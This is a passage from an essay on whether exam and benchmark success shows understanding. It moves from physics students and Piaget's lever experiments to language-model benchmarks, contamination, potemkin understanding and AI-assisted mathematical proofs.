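The current rises by half, so bulbs A and B become brighter. But more than 40% of the students thought the battery's current would stay the same, split in two where the paths divide, and rejoin afterwards. A student who thought this would correctly expect bulb C to dim but would be wrong about A, B and the battery. Each of the five parts was worth two points, and an unusually large number of students scored exactly two.

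The class averaged 6.9 out of 10 on the standard problem and 4.9 on the question about the bulbs. About 52% of the students had scores within three points of each other, 39% did substantially worse on the bulbs, and 9% did substantially worse on the standard problem. Several got 10 on the standard problem and 0 on the bulbs. Other pairs of questions that semester produced the same pattern.

The unfamiliar form of the bulb question or differences in marking might explain some of the gap, but neither explains why so many students made the same mistake about the current. Mazur concluded that the students had memorised procedures for solving standard problems. A student can write down and solve a circuit's equations without being able to picture what the current does, so a correct solution is only weak evidence of that ability.

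Understanding may still improve performance on standard problems. In 1991 Mazur replaced part of his lecturing with short conceptual questions that students discussed with their neighbours. The class averaged 85% on the Inventory after two months, compared with 78% the year before. He also gave them his 1985 final examination, and they averaged 69.4 out of 100, compared with 62.7 for the 1985 class. Crouch and Mazur (2001) report that both conceptual reasoning and problem solving improved over ten years of this teaching. These comparisons involve different groups of students, so they are not controlled experiments, but they give no sign that spending time on concepts made students worse at calculation.

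### Children who cannot say what they did

Mazur's students could calculate but lacked the concept. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied what looks like a similar pattern in young children, who often perform an action correctly before they can describe it. *Jean Piaget 1968-1979* (Ducret, 2000) summarises the experiments in Piaget's book *Success and Understanding*. In one of them, children had to use a pivoting bar to move an object such as a sugar lump up or down a table. To move the object up, they had to move their end of the bar down.

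Children of four and five managed this after a demonstration, by copying it. But they described their hand as having moved in the same direction as the object, and they could not predict what would happen if the pivot was moved away from the middle.

There is a good case for calling this success without understanding. The children gave a definite but false account, so their problem was not just a lack of words. They had also just seen somebody else do it. Piaget described how action was at first ahead of thought, and how thought gradually came to direct action. At the last stage in the lever experiments, children understood how several linked bars would move and could plan the whole sequence in advance.

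The case for practical understanding starts with the child's hand moving the right way. Adults speak their own language grammatically without being able to state its rules, and a child who watches the sugar may not notice what their hand is doing. Vergnaud (2002), a French psychologist who built on Piaget's work, holds that the first function of knowledge is to act and to succeed. He also writes of "theorems-in-action" (Vergnaud, 1996), relationships that people rely on when they act, whether or not they can express them. If understanding required a correct description, no crow or chimpanzee could have any, however well it did in a transfer test.

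Moving the pivot tests whether children can transfer what they have learned, and it doesn't depend on what they can say. Children of about six used the bar correctly from the start and broadly understood that it turned. But neither their actions nor their descriptions took account of where the pivot was, and one child added a second pivot to make the effect stronger. At seven or eight, children knew that moving the pivot would change how far one end travelled. The six-year-olds therefore seem to have had a practical understanding of only the simplest lever. The evidence that the youngest children understood is much weaker, because copying alone can explain their success.

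Piaget's experiments with a balance show a similar widening. At about six, children levelled a plank by putting equal weights in matching places on each side, often without thinking of one weight as counteracting the other. Later they also balanced one large weight against several small ones, and at nine or ten they began to consider distance from the pivot. A plank with one arm longer than the other can distinguish children at these different stages, whereas a plank that pivots at its centre cannot, because equal weights in matching places will level it.

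A fluent explanation can mislead an examiner too. Benny explained his rules readily and stuck to them under questioning. Hestenes interviewed sixteen physics graduate students and found that only two understood why things float. About a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle, the law that gives the size of the upward force, but did not know that the force arises because pressure increases with depth.

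### Why examinations work for people

Examiners can write informative questions for people because people who learn in similar ways tend to make similar mistakes. Benny and the boy Skemp taught both applied the rule for multiplying decimals to problems that weren't multiplication. In physics, everyday experience leads most students to much the same beliefs before their first lesson. When Swackhamer asked twenty students to explain their answers to the Inventory, they gave predictable reasons, very similar to those in earlier interviews. Hestenes and colleagues think the misconceptions are universal, so teachers need not repeat such interviews with every class.

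An examiner can make a correct answer stronger evidence of understanding by including common mistakes among the options. Suppose a question has five options, and students who understand the concept answer correctly 95% of the time. If the other students guess blindly, they will be right 20% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a correct answer is 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or about 4.8. If instead 80% of them choose a wrong option that matches a false belief they share, and the rest guess, only 4% will be right and the ratio rises to about 24. For a student who had a 50% chance of understanding the concept before the question, a correct answer raises that probability to 83% in the first case and 96% in the second.

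Real questions are less decisive, because students can also reach the right answer through a false belief. Swackhamer found that this happened fairly often, but that students who had the relevant concept rarely chose a wrong answer. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treat all but the highest scores as an upper limit on a student's understanding, and give more weight to a consistent pattern of answers than to any single one. They suggest dropping one question about combined forces because a student who thinks that only the stronger force determines the motion would also get it right.

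The method also requires that students work the answers out. Hestenes and colleagues warn that students can memorise answers to the Inventory, and Benny's habit of adjusting his work to the key would have let him get even well-chosen questions right without understanding them. The wrong answers are also based on what researchers have learned from questioning people, so an examiner who gives a human test to an AI system cannot assume that the same wrong answers will mislead it.

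## From a benchmark score to a claim about understanding

AI developers nevertheless give language models many tests that people wrote for other people, including school examinations and medical licensing questions, and often treat a high mark as a sign of reasoning or understanding. That conclusion takes several steps. GSM8K, for example, is a benchmark of school mathematics problems told in words, and a model gets credit for each final answer that matches the key. Someone might argue from a good score as follows:

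1. The model answered 95% of these problems correctly.
2. So it would answer about 95% of other school mathematics problems correctly.
3. So it can reason mathematically.
4. So it understands the mathematics.

Each conclusion is broader than the one before. Whether a benchmark score shows reasoning depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the capacity its users say it measures. Inferring understanding from reasoning also depends on which account of understanding is right.

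For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a model gets 95 out of 100 randomly chosen problems right, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

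Benchmark questions are seldom a random sample, and this is often a bigger problem than chance. Only 17% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and many used whatever questions were readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME questions would not predict how well it does with larger numbers.

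One score can also combine several abilities. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by giving models separate scores for recognising what a character believes and for using that fact. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) criticises total scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, for combining different abilities. Two models could both score 80% on MMLU, one mostly by recalling facts and the other mostly by working answers out.

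*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that a claim about an ability such as reasoning needs a theory of how that ability relates to other abilities. Researchers could then check whether models that do well on one test also do well on the tests that the theory connects with it, which a single score can't show.

Some benchmark designers stop short of claiming that their scores show understanding. Despite its title, *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) argues that its scores reflect "observed performance rather than underlying competence". This caution is sensible, because a language model wrote the questions, three others checked them and one of those three marked the answers. A high score could therefore partly reflect agreement among language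 models. A former science teacher who reviewed the questions also found that they did not fully match the school standards they were supposed to cover.

### Memorised questions and unintended cues

Developers train language models on text from across the web, where most benchmarks are public, so a model's training data may include the test questions. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen without any intention to cheat. One check is to test models on new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on a new set of problems similar to GSM8K, probably because contamination had raised their original scores. They still consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance in school mathematics.

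Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU. They searched the web for 513 of its questions and found much of the wording together with the correct answer for 13.8% of them. They also hid one wrong option in each question and had six older models fill it in. GPT-4o reproduced the missing text exactly for 15.6% of the questions. A model that had never seen a question would usually have little basis for doing this, though some wrong options are easy to guess, such as when the others are 10, 20 and 40.

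Reddy and Karmakar's headline figure, that models showed signs of having memorised 72.5% of the questions, is less reliable. It includes questions in which a model only filled in one missing word, which a fluent reader can often do from context. They also reworded 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, and the models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. But GPT-4o wrote the new versions and may have made some harder to follow. DeepSeek-R1, a capable reasoning model, scored only 29% on the original wording, barely better than guessing, which suggests a fault in the testing.

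A model can also answer an unseen question by using an unintended cue, as Clever Hans did. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense from 2011, the solver has to decide what a pronoun refers to. In one example, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house, and the owner must get "it" repaired. If "repaired" becomes "removed", the answer changes from the roof to the tree. But people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model could choose correctly by matching words that often occur together.

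Researchers tested this in 2021, as Ananya reports in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*. They altered the sentences until they made no sense, so people could not be expected to answer correctly. The language model RoBERTa was still right at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By then, other researchers had released a larger test, WinoGrande, with a procedure for filtering out sentences with such cues.

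Changing a familiar rule is another way to make memorised answers useless. Researchers gave GPT-4 sums in base nine, where 27 means two nines and seven. In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base nine it is 100. GPT-4 did better than chance in base nine but far worse than in base ten. Most people would also make more mistakes in base nine, so a drop in accuracy means little without a human comparison.

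The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes an experiment on analogy-making in her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture. In 2023, GPT-3 matched or beat people on several tests of analogy. In one, the solver learns that abc changes to abd and must say how pqrs should change. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then put the alphabet in a new order or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. The models' earlier scores were therefore poor evidence of a general ability to make analogies.

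*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) cites a similar effect in mathematics. In the 2024 GSM-Symbolic experiments, controlled changes to problems like those in GSM8K lowered models' scores. The paper adds tasks in invented languages, which were difficult for models that did well on established benchmarks. It attributes the difference mainly to weak construct validity in at least some of those benchmarks. It presents its results as evidence that the models work with abstract meanings rather than merely repeating text.

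### The potemkin argument

A test designed for people can fail to show whether a machine understands, even if the test has no leaked questions or accidental cues. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal argument for this. It starts from the premise that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways.

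Let X be the set of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept such as the haiku, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns 1 to each string it treats as valid and 0 to the others. The correct interpretation is f*. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have, and Fₗ is the set that language models might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings for which

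if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

In other words, anyone with a human interpretation who gets the keystone questions right has understood the concept.

Suppose people either understand what a haiku is or believe its middle line has eight syllables instead of seven. The table also includes a misunderstanding that no person has.

| Interpretation | The definition "5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem about traffic | A 5-8-5 poem about a frog |
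|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Believes the middle line has eight syllables | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accepts the definition but judges poems by whether they are about nature | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For people, the definition alone is enough to separate understanding from misunderstanding, so it forms a keystone set. A model with the last interpretation would also accept the definition but misjudge both poems. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. A potemkin is any string that such a model misjudges.

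"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines keystone questions as a small set that people can answer correctly only if they understand the concept. It proves that these questions are also a valid test of language models if models can misunderstand the concept in exactly the ways people can (Fₗ = Fₕ), and it concludes that benchmarks made for people are valid only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. The conclusion is too strong. A test can be valid for a model whose misunderstandings are unlike any person's, as long as each of them would make the model fail, and examiners can add questions that expose those misunderstandings. To do so, they need evidence about the mistakes that models make, which experience with pupils doesn't provide.

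Some evidence suggests that models organise concepts differently from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared how people and 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, anchor the meaning of abstract concepts. Even the strongest models' patterns correlated with people's at only about 0.37 on average, while people's patterns correlated with one another at about 0.92. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. But two people can have different associations with "justice" and both apply the word correctly, so this result makes it more likely that models misunderstand concepts in unfamiliar ways, but doesn't show that they do.

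### Defining and using a concept

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by treating a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models then had to classify examples, generate new ones under constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept.

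The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is the proportion of questions a model got wrong about concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | Published potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate looks worse than the other two because the researchers doubled it. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will get half of them wrong, so doubling the error rate makes guessing equal to 1. This is a reasonable way to compare a model with chance, but a reader could easily take 0.55 to mean that the models misclassified more than half the examples, when they were right almost three-quarters of the time.

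GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When asked to complete a poem in this scheme, it supplied "soft" to rhyme with "out", then correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme. In another case, it stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then gave 4 as the missing side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2.

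The researchers also tested whether models had a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept or several conflicting ones. They had each model produce an example or a non-example of the concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. The two answers conflicted about 11% of the time on average, which gives an incoherence score of 0.22 after the same doubling. The conflict rate was about 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model.

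Their last procedure does not need experts to mark the answers:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU. If it is right, it writes five related questions.
2. It answers each new question, and the researchers then present the answer to it again for marking.
3. They also have it write a slightly wrong answer and mark that.
4. They count a potemkin whenever the mark is not the one expected.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong.

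Mancoridis and colleagues describe the resulting rate as a lower bound. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the mark must be wrong. But the procedure misses any wrong answer that the model approves, so the true rate should be higher. The published average was 0.62, which is again a doubled figure, so the mark was unexpected about 31% of the time.

The reasoning works for mistakes in general, but not every mistake shows a misunderstanding of the concept. A model might write an ambiguous question, make an arithmetic error, or give a correct answer when it meant to give a wrong one. The 31% is therefore not a strict lower bound on how often models misunderstand concepts.

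### Whether people do better

People also misapply concepts they can define. Many schoolchildren can recite a definition they cannot use, and some of Hestenes's graduate students had similar trouble with Archimedes' principle. This suggests that a correct definition is not a keystone even for people, and that a model that defines a concept correctly but misuses it may be doing something people also do.

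Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They required models to define the concept and also classify up to four examples correctly, and found that performance on ten further questions improved only modestly. They also give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. But a person who had only memorised the definition might make some of those mistakes, so people's results on the same questions would be better evidence.

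Their definition also does not allow for slips. A model whose interpretation differs from f* on a single string counts as having misunderstood the concept. By that standard, Ryle's boy who tied a granny-knot by mistake would not understand reef-knots. The experiments are more persuasive than the definition, because the models failed far too often for occasional slips to explain the results.

More recent work suggests that the gap depends a good deal on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* studies how well models work out what other people know, believe and want. On the SimpleToM benchmark, a Llama model recognised a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted or judged the character's behaviour only 27.5% of the time. On another benchmark, OpenToM, the differences ranged from 8.5 points in the same direction to 0.8 points in the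 opposite direction. The researchers recovered part of the lost accuracy by changing how they tested the models, which suggests that the models already had some of the competence they seemed to lack.

### Checking the rule behind an answer

Erlwanger discovered Benny's false rules by asking him to explain his answers, and researchers have tried something similar with models. Ananya describes experiments in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 multiplied numbers and researchers checked every intermediate step. Some final answers were right even though the steps were completely wrong. After further training on multiplication, GPT-3 did almost perfectly on problems it had seen but poorly on new ones.

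Mitchell's group applied the method to a test of abstract reasoning called ConceptARC. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The designers built the puzzles around simple ideas such as inside and outside. According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), people solved 91% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 25%. Models then improved quickly, and an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a set of 100 puzzles from ARC, the harder test that ConceptARC is modelled on.

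For *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), the group had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 produce both a grid and a statement of the rule. They judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. Mitchell reports that the models gave the intended rule for about 70% of their correct grids, compared with about 90% for people.

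The models received each grid as rows of numbers that stood for colours, such as 8 for light blue. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Gemini's rule used the size of these numbers, although the designers had assigned them arbitrarily. The rule fitted the examples but produced a wrong grid. The rule from o3 did not describe the examples correctly, yet by chance it produced the right grid.

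The rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer. The researchers reply that the models' rules almost always matched their grids, even when the grids were wrong. This makes it more likely that the rule and the grid had a common source, but a stronger test would be to change the numbers that stand for the colours and see whether the answers change. Nothing in the puzzle excludes an unintended rule that fits every example, so using one is not exactly a mistake, but it does undermine the claim that a correct grid shows a grasp of horizontal and vertical.

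### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

An average score can hide unreliability. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly on one try. One always fails the same 3%, while the other has a 3% chance of failing any question on each try. If each model tries every question four times, the first gets all four tries right on 97% of the questions, but the second does so on only about 89% (0.97⁴).

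*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability on 544 questions that people find easy. One shows several coffee mugs, and the solver must count those without steam. The study grouped the questions into families of four closely related versions and tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

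Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, and they favoured failures that would look absurd, so the questions are not a fair sample of easy questions. The results show that leading models still have such weaknesses, but not how often they fail on simple questions in general. People also get bored and miscount mugs, so the fairest comparison would be with people who answered the same questions repeatedly.

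The failures also come more from seeing than from reasoning. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with questions about text or symbols. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions on seven kinds of visual task, likewise found that models were consistently weak where people have little difficulty.

People have lost much of their advantage over models on text-only tests. SimpleBench, a test with over 200 questions about everyday situations and verbal tricks, used to claim that ordinary people outperform every model, but that claim is now crossed out. The human average of 83.7% came from only nine people, so its earlier lead over Claude Fable's 81.9% was not strong evidence of a difference.

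A top benchmark score doesn't guarantee good work outside the benchmark. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group sets for an employee, although two of them lead the group's own index of AI capabilities. A model could understand much of a task and still fall short of that standard, but the result is a reason not to infer a general ability to do such work from a high rank on the index.

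### Failures that mislead

A low score can also mislead. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines must separate what each can do from the limits that a particular test imposes. The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen later gave the example of a test on sentences nested inside other sentences, for which people had received instructions and practice but language models had not. The models did much better when given comparable help in a prompt.

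A model may score poorly because it struggles with the required answer format. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of the benchmarks required some answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult for a model. They recommend testing that skill separately and allowing retries. Format was also the main obstacle for the lowest-scoring Qwen copies in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

Mitchell also describes work from 2024 in which small language models did poorly when researchers asked them whether sentences were grammatical. But the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences showed that they could distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Piaget may have similarly underestimated infants. He concluded that they did not understand that a toy hidden under a cloth still existed, because they didn't search for it. Later psychologists have argued that infants may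 forget the toy or be unable to coordinate the search.

Bayes' rule shows how much such obstacles matter. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model understands a concept. If models that understand it fail the test 30% of the time because of an awkward format, and models that don't understand it fail 60% of the time, a failure lowers the probability of understanding only to 33%. If a better format cuts the 30% failure rate to 5%, a failure lowers the probability to about 8%.

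Some potemkins may also be failures of this kind. A model that miscounts syllables will write bad haiku even if it has the right idea of what a haiku is. GPT-4o's rhyme is harder to explain this way, because the model later answered correctly that "soft" and "out" do not rhyme. It had this information but didn't use it when completing the poem. Whether that counts as a lack of understanding or a lapse in performance depends on how often it happens and how easily a different prompt prevents it.

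In the ConceptARC experiments, scoring only the models' answers would have overstated their grasp of the rules in some cases and understated it in others. Given the grids as numbers, models sometimes reached the right answer through the wrong rule. Given the same grids as pictures, they solved few puzzles, but in some cases they stated the intended rule and then failed to draw the correct result because they had misjudged the size of the grid.

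## New combinations and new proofs by language models

A language model can answer a question it has never seen by combining pieces of answers it has seen. Epstein's pigeons did something similar when they reached the banana by joining actions they had learned separately. In 2023, some researchers attributed models' successes at multi-step problems to this kind of recombination. AI systems have since proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove. If a system can combine ideas that well, it is much less clear that recombination counts against its understanding.

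### Matching pieces of a calculation

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested whether models follow a procedure or match pieces of examples from their training. One task was long multiplication, which the researchers drew as a graph. To multiply 7 by 49, for example:

1. Multiply 7 by 9 to get 63. Write the 3 and carry the 6.
2. Multiply 7 by 4 to get 28, and add the 6 to get 34.
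3. Put the 34 in front of the 3 to get 343.

Each number is a point on the graph, with arrows leading to it from the numbers used to calculate it. A point and everything that leads to it form a fragment, which may also occur in other problems. The problems 7 × 49 and 7 × 89 start with the same step, so a model trained on 7 × 89 has already been trained on part of the calculation for 7 × 49.

The researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes it had practised, but badly on larger ones. Neither training it on the intermediate steps nor training it for much longer helped with the larger problems. The longer training cost $90,000 and was meant to test whether the model would grok multiplication.

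The fragments behind the models' correct answers had appeared in training considerably more often than those behind their wrong answers. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models largely matched fragments instead of reasoning through the problems. That evidence is only a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier to compute. But the models' written work supports the conclusion. For 4-digit by 2-digit problems, a size absent from that training, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the written steps. A model that relied on those steps would seldom reach the right answer after a mistake.

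The paper also explains that longer problems should be harder because small chances of error compound over many steps. With an independent 1% chance of error at each step, a model completes 10 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Dziri and colleagues suggested that this might be an inherent limit of models that write one token after another. However, their argument assumes that a model recovers from a mistake only by luck. A model that checks its work and corrects its mistakes can avoid this limit, and none of the models in these experiments was a reasoning model.

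### More combinations than the training text could contain

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, expected models to combine skills in new ways. They assume that each piece of text draws on a random set of basic skills. From this assumption and the steady improvement of language models with size, they derive that a model should become competent at combinations of skills at about the same scale as at the individual skills. Most combinations never occur in the training text, so the model would have to manage many it had never seen.

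Both then helped to design a test of this prediction. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing. Each question combines a few skills with a topic, all chosen at random, and the model must write a short passage that uses all the skills, stays on the topic and makes sense. In one question, the topic was duelling and the skills were metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and the statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is true of most members of a group). GPT-4 wrote as a duellist whose victory was as certain as an object's fall to the ground, who was nimble like most duellists of such reputation, and who could lose only because of uneven ground. The researchers also took the test, and needed more than seven minutes for each question with four skills.

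GPT-4 got full marks on 94% of the sets of two skills, 52% of the sets of four and 29% of the sets of six, counting the best of three attempts. Most of the other models could hardly manage sets of three.

To work out whether GPT-4 could have seen these combinations before, Yu and colleagues removed the 17 commonest skills. The remaining 84 can be chosen five at a time in about 31 million ways, which makes 3.1 billion combinations with the topics. The proportion of these that the training text could contain is at most about

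pₛᵏ × pₜ × L,

where k is the number of skills, pₛ is how often an average skill occurs (at most 1.44% of the time), pₜ is the same for an average topic (0.22%), and L is the number of sentences in the training text (50 billion).

| | Five skills | Six skills |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations that the training text could contain, at most | 7% | 0.1% |
| Combinations on which GPT-4 got full marks, under stricter marking | 12% | 8% |
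| Successes that must have been new, at least | about 40% | about 99% |

The last row assumes that GPT-4 succeeded with every combination it had seen. Even then, many of its successes must have been new.

These figures are less certain than they look. The formula assumes that the skills are independent, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. They also used a public collection of text in place of GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not released. If the real training text were ten times larger, the limit for five skills would be 70% and the argument would fail, but the limit for six would still be only 1%. The six-skill result, however, depends on very few passages. If the test drew 100 sets from all 101 skills, only about 32 would have avoided the common skills, so a score of 8% would mean two or three successful passages. GPT-4 also graded its own passages.

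Success on Skill-Mix is still harder to explain away than the pigeons' performance. Epstein's trainers chose the three or four actions that a bird would need for a particular problem, whereas Skill-Mix chooses the parts at random and the model has to make them fit together. This takes some sensitivity to what each part does. A red herring, for example, works only if the reader could mistake it for something relevant.

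### Invented languages

In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", and many people now use the phrase to mean that models only reproduce statistical patterns in text. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* tests a strong version of this view, that a model's behaviour depends on surface regularities such as which words tend to occur together. The researchers described invented languages to five models without examples of correct output. They designed the languages so that a correct answer would look very unlike ordinary text, and collected 50 answers from each model for each set of rules.

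One experiment used pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as *qw*. In one condition, the prompt listed the pairs, but the task was to write an ordinary English story. In the other, the prompt described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and the task was to write a story in that language. If models merely repeated what they had just read, the stories in both conditions should have contained about the same number of rare pairs. The table shows the median percentage of each story's letter pairs that came from the list.

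| Model | Asked for English | Asked for the new language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen, reasoning before it answers | 2.1% | 63% |

These models evidently responded to the prompt's instructions about the letter pairs. Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, hardly used the pairs in either condition.

In a harder experiment, the models had to translate from one invented language into another. In the first language, the endings *-qw*, *-jx* and *-kz* marked the past, present and future. In the second, *-jx* marked the past, *-kz* the present and *-qw* the future, so a model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. The models had to apply about 15 such rules at once. All five came closer to the correct translation than random strings did.

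A second translation task had about 17 rules and used mainly numbers and punctuation, so the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen's median score was 0.65 when it reasoned before answering. GPT-4o was next best, with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero. Qwen did far worse when it answered without reasoning first. In 2023, training GPT-3 on written steps had not helped it with larger multiplications. Qwen's improvement with reasoning is a sign that later models made better use of such steps, though the two tasks are very different.

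The paper presents these results as proof that models can form some abstractions based on meaning, but does not claim that they understand as people do. Exact translations were rare even for Qwen. The paper acknowledges that almost anything a model does counts as pattern matching if the patterns can be as abstract as one likes. For example, a model might have learned a general procedure for replacing one symbol with another and applied it 17 times. This would still be recombination, but of procedures that work for symbols the model has never seen used that way. On an ability-based account, a system that can apply new rules to new material has at least part of what it takes to understand those rules.

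### New results in mathematics

An AI system that finds a new proof cannot be recalling a stored answer. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that if a map given by polynomials satisfies a certain condition on its derivatives, other polynomials can undo it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

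In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, and it determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

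The proof recombines earlier mathematics, as human proofs do. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says it descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov. That argument proves a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials. It depends on the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeats. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 can have at most 10 different roots that each repeat 10 times. One can find how often a root repeats by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the argument does not apply directly to them.

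Alpöge writes that he set the direction by combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting. He and Claude then considered chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed a chain of √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X (1,000 links when X is 1,000,000), because each link would imitate a repetition of a root. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

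This is some of the best public evidence that Claude grasped an idea in the proof. Claude gave a reason for the length of the chain based on what each link had to do, and means-end understanding is a grasp of this kind of connection. But the account comes from an Anthropic employee, who picked the example as the most striking of dozens. The example would be weaker evidence if Claude had first proposed many other lengths that failed.

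### Three claims about a proof

Someone who says that AI has conquered the Riemann hypothesis might mean that the system found a correct proof, which is settled. They might also mean that the system understands why the theorem holds, or that people now do, and neither of those is settled.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports how volunteers checked the proof within a day of its release. They confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and that several independent programs accept every step. Two of those programs come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland lists checks on all 175,187 files in the proof and finds that its main theorems depend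 only on Lean's three standard axioms.

None of these checks required anyone to follow the argument. McBurnett reports in *After the heroes* (2026) that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said after the announcement, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge released the code without an ordinary paper. Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000.

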